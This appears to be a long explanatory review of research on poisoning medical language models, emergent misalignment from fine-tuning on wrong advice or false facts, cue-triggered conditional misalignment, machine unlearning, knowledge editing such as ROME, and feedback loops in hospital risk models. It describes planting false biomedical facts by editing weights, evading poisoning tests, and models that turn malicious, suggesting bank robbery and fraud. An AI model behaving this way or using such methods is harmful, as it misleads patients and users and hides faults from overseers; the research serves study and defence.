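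The researchers are mostly right that GPT-4o's benchmark scores were similar after ordinary and harmful training, but some scores differed. The vaccine version scored 69.9% on MedMCQA after harmful training and 73.6% after ordinary training, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The drug version scored 61.2% on PubMedQA after harmful training and 67.7% after ordinary training. The version for diagnostic tests did slightly better on all three benchmarks after harmful training. A hospital would be unlikely to notice such differences, since it would have no clean copy of the same model for comparison.

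This attack is quite different from planting a few articles in a huge collection of text. In the strongest version, every fine-tuning example was harmful, as could happen if a hospital downloaded a model that someone had deliberately altered. Such a person would not need training data, since Han, Nebelung and colleagues, in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The models Yang and colleagues studied all date from 2024 or earlier, although the newer ones were no more resistant than the older ones.

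Yang and colleagues looked for signs that could reveal a poisoned model. Rewording the questions reduced the attack's success on GPT-4o by an average of 43 percentage points, so inconsistent answers to reworded questions could be a warning. The reduction for Llama-3.3 70B was only 17 points, and an attacker who expected the test could largely defeat it. Harmful training also left larger values in the weights that LoRA had added to Llama-3.3 70B. Shrinking the largest values reduced the attack's success on X-ray recommendations from 100% to 72%, but had less effect on other tasks. The size of the weights is also hard to use as a test, because a hospital would need a clean version of the model to know what size is normal.

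## Language models fine-tuned on wrong advice and false facts

Harmful fine-tuning made the medical models give bad advice on the tasks it covered, but such training can also affect behaviour far beyond those tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for harmful behaviour that appears across many subjects after fine-tuning on bad examples in one narrow subject. Wrong car-repair advice and wrong arithmetic can also cause it. A few hundred correct examples can remove most of it, although some may remain in situations that general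 tests do not cover.

### Wrong answers in eight fields

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how widely this happens. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a right answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers had more technical detail and errors that were harder to spot. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

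They then asked each copy 44 questions on a wide range of subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers, counting one as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong advice made GPT-4o misaligned across these questions, and no set of right advice did. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

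On average, the subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than the obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Copies trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave satirical or absurd replies, which the grader classed as incoherent, and the researchers replaced incoherent replies with new ones.

All of these errors came from a model instructed to be wrong. People's accidental mistakes had a much weaker effect. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on data from real people, including about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 pieces of vulnerable code. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they had also become incoherent. In versions that still wrote coherently, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned.

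### Forgotten safety training as an explanation

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on right answers did not make it misaligned, even though the training used just as many examples from the same fields as the sets of wrong answers. This is evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment is another case of forgetting, similar to how fine-tuning on harmless puzzles can make a model forget to refuse harmful requests.

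Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers already counted as misaligned, mostly in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary version. Since it had no safety training to lose, the main failure is that the model learns something wrong, and what it learns is much broader than the wrong answers themselves.

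### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what the model had learned, the OpenAI researchers looked at its internal state, the long list of numbers it computes for each token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a large dictionary. Each pattern is called a feature, and people can guess what it represents by reading the texts in which it is most active. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, which the researchers narrowed down as follows:

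1. They measured how active each feature was on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and selected 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen.
2. They added each candidate to the internal state of the original GPT-4o, replacing the state h with h + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. They kept the features that made the model misaligned.
3. They subtracted the same features from the fine-tuned models to see whether misalignment fell.

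Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm.

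Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can then lower the loss by making the model more likely to imitate a character who would give such answers, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

An example with invented numbers shows how car advice could have this effect. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the speaker it imitates is malicious rather than helpful. A malicious speaker gives wrong answers half the time, and a helpful one does so 1% of the time. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds by 50, so two of them raise the probability of malice from 0.1% to 71%. Each right answer roughly halves the odds, so the helpful speaker remains the better explanation as long as fewer than about 15% of the answers are wrong. Gradient descent does not calculate odds like this, but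 the example shows that an answer about brakes can be evidence about who is speaking.

An earlier control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this account. They trained models on the same insecure code, but in this data the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. A helpful speaker might well provide it, and the resulting models did not become misaligned on general questions. OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments also fit this account. When researchers rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers, it became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The training signal was only a score, so o3-mini could not have copied malice from another model's answers.

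Adding and subtracting features gives better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it does not show that one feature explains everything. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy.

### Mixtures of right and wrong answers

Real training data usually contains right answers as well as wrong ones. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share that were wrong. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while for code the share had to reach 75%. The toxic persona feature was more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

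A model that scores zero may still have been affected by the training. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful chat. They asked the models eight general questions, then asked them again with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python code. The instruction resembled the insecure training examples but asked for nothing harmful. The table shows how many answers were misaligned.

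| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, general | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, general | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The harmful answers were as varied as before, but they appeared mainly when something in the question resembled the bad training data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

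Mixing in 10% chat data was enough to hide the problem in GPT-4o, but 25% secure code was not enough in OpenAI's mixtures. This is probably because helpful chat resembles the general test questions much more than secure code does, so training on chat directly corrects the answers to those questions.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Such data fit a speaker who is malicious only around fish better than one who is always malicious or always helpful.

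### Which wrong examples matter most

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI tested whether removing the worst training examples would prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on OpenAI's examples of wrong advice about cars, careers and education, mainly using OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights.

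They ranked the examples by comparing gradients. For each piece of advice, they computed the gradient of its loss, g, and compared it with m, the gradient that would make misaligned answers more likely to the test questions:

influence = (g·m) / (|g| |m|)

The cosine similarity between two examples' gradients is their dot product, which predicts transfer and interference between the examples, divided by the gradients' lengths so that only their directions count. A high value means that learning the advice also pushes the model towards misaligned answers. A second method, which also accounts for the curvature of the loss, worked slightly better.

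After training on the full set of wrong career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it only to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, caused roughly as much misalignment as training on the full set.

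That is far fewer than the 1,500 wrong health answers in the OpenAI mixture that first produced misalignment. The two experiments used different models and subjects, so the comparison is rough. But the OpenAI mixture also contained 4,500 correct answers, which suggests that the proportion of wrong answers matters more than their number. The same may be true of planted medical falsehoods.

The most influential advice tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident. One answer told a person to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A suggestion that an experienced analyst take a beginner's course in Excel was among the least influential. These qualities explained only part of the ranking, and Paulo and colleagues write that they have no convincing account of the rest. The ranking also varied between models. A list made with one model usually worked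 less well for another, so a developer could not rely on a single list of dangerous examples.

### Five levels of wrongness

Bad advice about health or cars could hurt someone who followed it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems, trivia, cooking questions and the rules of sports to test whether false answers with no harmful content can also cause misalignment.

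The researchers first told a model to answer each question wrongly, then had it rewrite each answer three times so that every version was more wrong than the last. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, the model gave Madrid at level 1, London at level 3 and the middle of the Gulf of Mexico at level 5. In mathematics, a level 1 solution might contain one slip at the end, while a level 5 solution was mostly nonsense.

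The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, separately on each level. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, so it had not simply broken down. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, had already stopped refusing harmful requests at level 1, while its misalignment kept rising with each level. Loss of safety training and emergent misalignment can therefore occur in the same run but respond differently to the data.

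Before fine-tuning, the researchers also measured how strongly the model favored the right answer over each level of wrong answer, using the probabilities it gave to right and wrong options in multiple-choice questions. The more strongly it favored the right answer, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning. The correlation was above 0.8 in all four subjects on Betley and colleagues' questions, and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

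This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. But the difference OpenAI found was small, and its scoring left out absurd answers. Using OpenAI's data, Paulo and colleagues also found that clearly wrong advice had a somewhat larger effect. On balance, the evidence suggests that more blatant falsehoods cause more misalignment, at least when other things are equal.

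### Surviving belief in twelve single facts

Developers sometimes teach models new facts that contradict old ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues studied this by changing one fact at a time. They started with 20 candidate facts and kept the 12 for which the model clearly favoured the true version. In one case, they taught the model that the United Kingdom had voted to remain in the European Union in 2016.

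For each fact, the researchers had a model answer 120 questions under one of two sets of instructions. In the first, they told it to answer incorrectly, always on the basis of the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. In the second, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. They call the resulting data sets "instructed-false" and "immersive-false". They removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers. They also made matching sets of true answers.

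After fine-tuning on the instructed-false answers, every model stated the false fact when asked. To see what lay behind the answers, the researchers used a linear probe. This is a simple formula that takes the dot product of the model's internal state with a fixed list of numbers, chosen so that true statements generally score higher than false ones. They then calculated

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

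Suppose statements saying Britain left the EU score 2.0 on average, statements saying it stayed score 0.5, and the spread is 1.0. The surviving belief is 1.5, so the model's internal state still favours the truth even though its answers do not. A value below zero means that the false version now scores higher.

Across the facts, misalignment rose with surviving belief, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. The most misaligned models asserted the falsehood while their internal state still favoured the truth. The exception was a false fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than its surviving belief would predict. The 0.96 correlation appears to exclude Pluto and comes from a very small sample.

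Immersive-false data caused less misalignment than instructed-false data on 11 of the 12 facts, although both taught the same falsehood. On the remaining fact, about mitochondria, the two caused equal misalignment on the AISI questions. After immersive-false training, the probe usually scored the false version above the true one, so the coherent story had apparently replaced the old fact more completely. That is worse for accuracy, since the model has lost the right answer as well as learned a wrong one, but better for general behaviour.

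### Whether disbelief causes the misalignment

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that misalignment comes from the inconsistency between what a model states and what it still represents as true. This fits the character hypothesis, since dishonest speakers assert what they believe to be false. But their results are mainly correlations, and other explanations remain possible.

In the first experiment, disbelief and wrongness rose together, so either could have caused the misalignment. The comparison of two framings holds the falsehood constant but changes both the training text and the belief. The instructed-false answers came from a model told to deceive, and their wording might still reflect that deception after the instructions were removed. A simple word-counting program could tell the two sets of answers apart. Belief also cannot fully explain the misalignment, because instructed-false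 data still caused more of it at the same level of surviving belief.

A stronger test would keep the style of the data the same and vary what the model knew beforehand. The facts that the researchers discarded would suit this test because they concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the model had no true beliefs about them to contradict. If disbelief causes the misalignment, teaching false versions of those events should do little harm. The researchers leave such events to future work. They also have not shown that a true update causes misalignment when it contradicts outdated knowledge, although their account implies that it could.

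### False facts that look harmless

Filters that search training data for harmful content miss almost all false-fact examples, because a false statement about a referendum, for instance, doesn't contain the kind of content they look for. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact data sets, and GPT-4o, used as a judge of harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged between 76% and 99% of the examples in sets of dangerous medical and financial advice.

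Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also checked the data with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal state that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. This method did detect false facts, but it gave similar scores to instructed-false and immersive-false data, so the scores did not predict how much misalignment would follow. General misalignment tests after training would still have caught the problem, because these models misbehaved without any special cue.

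### Repair with benign examples

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. The researchers give the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but both are far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the misalignment. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels even after 180 steps.

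The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health examples corrected the model's general behavior, but they probably overlapped too little with the insecure code to overwrite what the model had learned from it.

Dubiński and colleagues checked what such a repair might miss by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Misaligned answers to general questions fell almost to zero. When the researchers asked for answers in the code format, 0.41% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. That is about ten of the 2,400 answers they collected, with 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models. The rate is far lower than the 22.3% that mixing had hidden.

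Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The training eliminated misalignment in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks on their own.

Another approach, called inoculation prompting, tries to prevent the damage during the original fine-tuning. Developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as telling the model that it is malicious, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. This greatly reduced misalignment on general questions, but repeating the instruction after training could still trigger it. In GPT-4.1 models trained on false trivia, repeating the instruction produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6%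 if GPT-4.1 had written them. For models trained on insecure code, even an instruction to be truthful could trigger misalignment.

Testers who know what was wrong with the training data can include suitable cues in their questions. Otherwise, they would have to guess that a request about fishing or a code template might matter. The toxic persona feature might help, since in OpenAI's mixtures it became more active before general tests detected a problem. But it is not yet clear whether it would reveal a model that misbehaves only when cued.

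## Removing a falsehood from a trained model

Deleting a false record from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it. Developers can train a new model without the record, try to remove its effect from the existing weights (machine unlearning), or change selected weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact (knowledge editing). Each option has serious limits. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* that retraining an image network did nothing to remove one kind of planted error when they had identified less than 80% of the bad examples. Editing usually changes the chosen answer, but the model often still gives other answers that follow from the old fact, and thousands of edits can ruin it.

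### Why deletion does not work

After training on B with the wrong label, the two-weight model has the weights (0.04, −1.28). Neither weight contains the error by itself. Setting the second weight to zero changes the answers at A, B and C to 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03. All three are wrong, including the one at C, which had been right.

Reversing the training steps that used the false record would not work either. Those steps changed the weights, which affected every later gradient, so subtracting only those steps does not produce the model that would have existed without the record.

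### Retraining without the bad data

To retrain a model, developers remove the examples they have identified as bad, reset the weights to new random values and repeat the original training on the remaining examples. The new model cannot have learned anything from the removed examples, so researchers judge quicker methods by how closely the resulting models match it. However, each correction takes about as much computation as the original training.

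This standard assumes that developers know which examples to remove. They do when someone asks a company to delete personal records, but a developer who finds false data by checking a sample will usually find only part of it. Goel and colleagues call the task of repairing a model in this situation corrective unlearning. They tested it with two kinds of bad data in a set of 50,000 small photographs:

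- They added a white patch to 500 images and gave them all the same label, so the network learned to give that label to any image with the patch.
- They swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs.

Retraining steadily improved accuracy on cats and dogs as the researchers identified more of the swapped labels. Accuracy on images with the patch did not improve until they had identified at least 80% of the planted examples, or 400 of the 500. As with the trigger phrases in poisoned text, no clean example contradicts what the model learned from the patch, whereas correctly labelled cats offset mislabelled ones.

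### Machine unlearning

Unlearning starts from the trained model. The developer separates the examples to remove, called the forget set, from those to keep, called the retain set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists gradient ascent among the common methods for language models. It reverses the sign of the usual training step:

new weights = old weights + η∇L_forget

Raising the loss on the forget set makes the model less likely to give the old answers. Developers can add ordinary training steps on the retain set to limit the damage elsewhere.

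Gradient ascent moves the model away from a wrong answer, but not necessarily towards the right one. In the two-weight model, the loss for the label −1 at B rises whether the answer moves up towards 0.6 or down towards −3. Either change may be acceptable for removing private data, but only one corrects the error.

Goel and colleagues compared retraining with four unlearning methods:

- Fine-tuning on the retain set relies on the network to forget the bad examples.
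- The "bad teacher" method trains the network to give random outputs on the forget set and its old outputs on the retain set.
- Scrub alternates between moving the outputs away from the old ones on the forget set and keeping them close on the retain set.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) uses Fisher information to find weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set, and shrinks them. Elastic weight consolidation uses the same measure to protect weights.

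None of the methods handled both kinds of error when the researchers had identified 80% or less of the bad examples. SSD removed the effect of the patch when only 10% of them were identified, but it lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 8.9 percentage points. It did not help with cats and dogs.

The difference seems to depend on how widely each error was spread over the weights. For the patch, SSD found a few weights with importance ratios as high as 800, which made them easy to target, but no ratio reached 200 for the swapped labels.

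Scrub did better on scans of lymph nodes, where the network could only answer cancer or no cancer. With two possible answers, moving away from the wrong one leads to the right one. A false sentence about a drug usually has many alternatives, and most of them are also false.

### Whether removed knowledge returns

A model may stop giving an answer but keep much of what it needs to produce it. Researchers test for this by briefly fine-tuning the model after unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used this test on a version of Llama 2 that had learned about invented authors and then unlearned some of them. Fine-tuning on the removed material quickly restored it after unlearning with gradient ascent and two other common methods. The study's own method, DareU, resisted relearning better, though not as well as retraining without the material.

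Such a test needs a comparison with a model retrained without the material, because any model can learn the material afresh during the test. If the unlearned model learns it faster than the retrained one, that suggests the removal was incomplete. *BLADE* (2026) reports that a single pass through the removed data worsened the results of both unlearning methods it tested, but without this comparison the result does not show how much knowledge had survived.

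Harmless data can also bring knowledge back. *BLUR* (2025) found that models that had unlearned hazardous biology regained some of it after fine-tuning on general text, and regained more when the new data overlapped more with the removed data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that some knowledge may be impossible to separate from what the developer wants to keep. If the two depend on each other, unlearning one can damage the other, and restoring the retained material can bring back what was removed. It also found that relearning usually needed fewer examples when their format matched that of the data used for unlearning, so a test in a different format could miss knowledge the model still has.

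*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports one of the more durable results, using a method called JensUn. After 400 steps of JensUn and further fine-tuning on unrelated data, a model's accuracy on the removed facts was 3%. The researchers then retrained a model on two of the five removed topics. Its accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000, so the removal was not permanent.

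### Editing one fact with ROME

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer to a specified new one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME). ROME treats one weight matrix W, in a middle MLP layer of a language model, as a memory that returns a value for each key. For an input key k, the matrix outputs the value v = Wk.

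For example, a model knows that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The key is the input to W at the last token of the tower's name, and the value carries what the model recalls about the tower. To move the tower to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. It runs the model on the name after 50 short pieces of random text and averages the inputs that reach W. This gives the key k*.
2. It searches for an output v* that would make the model answer "Paris", without yet changing any weights. A penalty discourages changes in what the model takes the Space Needle to be.
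3. It changes W so that k* produces v*:

new W = W + u(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where u = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The update multiplies a column of numbers, u, by a row of numbers, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The result is a matrix of rank one, which means all its rows are multiples of the same row. The numerator of u is the gap between the new value and the old one.

The matrix C summarises the keys that arise in a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the changes that make k* produce v*, this one alters the outputs for the sampled keys least, as measured by squared error. The output for any other key k changes by u times the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k, so it stays the same if that number is zero.

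Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% of reworded prompts. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other places in Seattle, the true answer remained more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer inserted every false fact but reduced the figure for neighbouring subjects to 10.3%. ROME's edits work in one direction only, so editing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer to a question about Seattle's best-known landmark.

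The formula protects other keys whether or not their values are right. It also applies to the two-weight model, because that model's weights form a matrix with one row. Suppose the sample used to compute C contains input A 100 times and the input (0, 1) once, and an edit corrects the answer at B.

| | A (right: 1) | B (right: 0.6) | C (right: 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the wrong label | 0.04 | −1 | 0.8 |
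| Retraining on B with the right label | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ROME's formula, protecting mainly A | 0.05 | 0.6 | −0.38 |

Ordinary retraining also repairs the ruined answer at input A, whereas the edit preserves it. The edit also damages the answer at input C, which was not in the sample.

### Planting false medical statements

The same operation can insert an error as easily as correct one. Han and colleagues, the medical researchers who altered about 1% of a model's weights, used a rank-one change to plant 1,025 false biomedical statements. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), reports results for 1,038 statements in GPT-J:

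| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False answer more probable than the true one | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| The same, with reworded prompts | 3.9% | 95.0% |
| Perplexity | 7.82 | 7.82 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. It averages over so much text that one false fact is unlikely to affect it. The researchers averaged their results over separate attacks, so the unchanged perplexity does not show that a model could learn a thousand falsehoods at once without harm.

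In the 2024 study, researchers also planted false statements in Llama-3 8B, written to fit questions from the US medical licensing exam. The altered model's answers differed from the original's 36.0% of the time, and some of the new answers may have been right. Most answers stayed the same, so a planted falsehood does not always affect the conclusions that should follow from it, and corrections have the same weakness.

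### Consequences that do not change

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses the musician Prince to illustrate the problem. If an edit gives him a different sibling, the model should also give the new sibling's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should name the new sibling when asked who the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is.

*SUIT* (2025) tested three newer methods, AlphaEdit, MEMIT and SUIT itself, on 100 single edits each. They scored between 19% and 26% on logical consequences. All three scored zero on questions that reach the subject indirectly, like the one about Paisley Park. This may be because the edit depends on a key that forms at Prince's name, and a question that never names him doesn't produce this key in the edited layer. The identical zeros could also be due to a quirk of the test.

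*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares editing against SCR, which stores new facts as text and supplies the relevant ones when a user asks a question. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning. The consequences include other names for the subject, causal links and reversed relations.

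| Method | New fact, single edit | New fact, repeated edits | Consequences, single edit | Consequences, repeated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 36.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 46.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 85.0% | 90.0% | 41.9% | 45.3% |

In this test, ROME's score for a single new fact is far below the 99.9% it got in Meng and colleagues' test, partly because the model had to write out a correct answer rather than just rate one word as more likely than another. In some cases, an edited model began with the right word but returned to the outdated fact as it reasoned.

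SCR did much better, but it leaves the old fact in the weights. It also makes answers slower, and it works only when the system finds the right text.

Another approach is to teach the consequences along with the fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains models on stories about a change and on questions that take several steps to answer. Over five batches of edits, these models applied the new facts better than models trained with rival methods. Their performance on the earlier batches fell modestly, and their MMLU scores did not fall.

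### Damage from repeated edits

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. With both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the model failed after 2,000 edits, losing its general language ability as well as the edited facts. It did not fail when the researchers calculated all 10,000 edits together, so the number of facts was not the cause of the failure. Similarly, McCloskey and Cohen's network could master two lists together but not in sequence.

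The cause appears to be growth in the weights. Liu and colleagues prove upper limits on this growth under certain conditions. If a method makes each edit without accounting for earlier ones, as MEMIT does, the limit is proportional to the number of edits, t. If it also protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the limit is proportional to 1 + log t. Between 100 and 10,000 edits, the first limit grows a hundredfold, while the second less than doubles.

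The paper's own method keeps a running summary of the edited keys and measures each new gap against the original weights. In exact arithmetic, every step then gives the same result as calculating all the edits together, and the growth stays below a fixed limit. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Edits | New answer given | Reworded question | Unrelated answers preserved | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
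| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The method prevented a collapse, but even in the first row of results, the model gave its original answer to only 11.3% of unrelated prompts. On a second data set, this figure stayed between 37% and 38%. The model also gave the new answers to only about half of the reworded questions.

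Two studies offer different explanations of how small edits cause such wide damage. Ren and colleagues point to directions in a model's internal state where the normal signal is very weak. A change of 0.1 hardly matters where the signal is usually about 10, but where the signal is usually 0.001, the same change is a hundred times as large as the signal. These distortions accompanied worse editing results for ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the damage to repeated edits that disrupt the strongest directions of the weight matrices. Protecting those directions preserved general abilities better in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Both explanations could be right, since one concerns internal states and the other weights.

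Some models tolerate repeated edits better than others. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made 100 edits in a row with ROME, and about 99% of them still held at the end. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), by contrast, the performance of two methods based on fine-tuning fell almost to zero after 250 edits to models that process both images and text. A model edited with these methods did much better on recent edits than on early ones, which indicates that later edits had overwritten earlier ones.

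### Why overwriting rarely removes a chosen error

Training can erase much of a model's knowledge and still leave a particular error in place, because the forgetting is untargeted. Suppose an update changes 5% of a model's answers at random. A model with 10,000 right answers loses about 500 of them, which is serious forgetting, but any one wrong answer has a 95% chance of staying the same. If a falsehood appears in ten answers, including rewordings and consequences, nine or ten of them will probably survive. Any that change may become wrong in another way.

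In practice, updating a model mostly changes answers that overlap with the new data, and that data seldom deals with an error nobody has noticed.

Training on a correction targets the error only through the examples it uses. Once the model answers those correctly, the loss is close to zero and gradient descent changes almost nothing else. The model can then output the new fact while its internal state still favours the old one, as happened in the false-fact experiments. Emergent misalignment was easier to repair because it affected answers on many subjects, so correct examples from different subjects could reduce it. Correcting a false belief about one drug requires training data that includes that drug and the questions whose answers depend on it.

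## A hospital risk model retrained on records it has altered

Retraining can remove an error only if the new data contradicts it, and a hospital model's predictions can change that data. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. If the doctors believe the prediction and switch to palliative care, which relieves suffering but does not try to prolong life, the patient may die. The record of the death is accurate, but a model retrained on it learns that such patients die, although this one could have lived. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this loop and found that a model that was never updated could end up better than one retrained every year. Correct predictions can also spoil the data, because a patient whom doctors save may look in the records like one who was never in danger.

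### How a false alarm becomes a recorded death

The loop leads to error amplification, in which a deployed model's errors grow because its wrong predictions alter the records used to retrain it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, give a rule for what each record will show:

- If the patient would have died anyway, the record shows a death.
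- If the patient would have survived but the model predicts death, the record shows a death with probability p.
- Otherwise, the record shows survival.

The probability p combines the chance that doctors follow a wrong prediction with the chance that the patient then dies. The expected number of corrupted records is

p × false positive rate × number of patients who would have survived

Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 would die whatever the model predicted. With a false positive rate of 10%, the model wrongly predicts death for 900 of the other 9,000. If p = 1, all 900 die, and the records show 1,900 deaths instead of 1,000. If p = 0.5, about 450 of them die. Most of the simulations use p = 1, which means that doctors act on every false alarm and every patient affected dies. Adam and colleagues describe this as a worst case.

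Under the rule, only false alarms change outcomes. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, the patient gets normal treatment and dies, and the record is correct. The rule leaves out correct alarms that help doctors save a patient.

Checking against the facts would expose a mislabelled photograph or a false sentence about a vaccine, but these death records would pass. To find the error in them, a hospital would have to know what would have happened under a different treatment.

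### Why the model can seem to improve

Before deploying a model, hospitals often run a silent trial, in which doctors do not see the model's predictions for new patients. The table compares such a trial with actual use, assuming the model in the example correctly predicts 700 of the 1,000 unavoidable deaths.

| What the records show | Silent trial | In use, p = 0.5 | In use, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
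| Deaths | 1,000 | 1,450 | 1,900 |
| Share of predicted deaths that happened | 44% | 72% | 100% |
| Share of deaths that the model predicted | 70% | 79% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5.3% | 0% |

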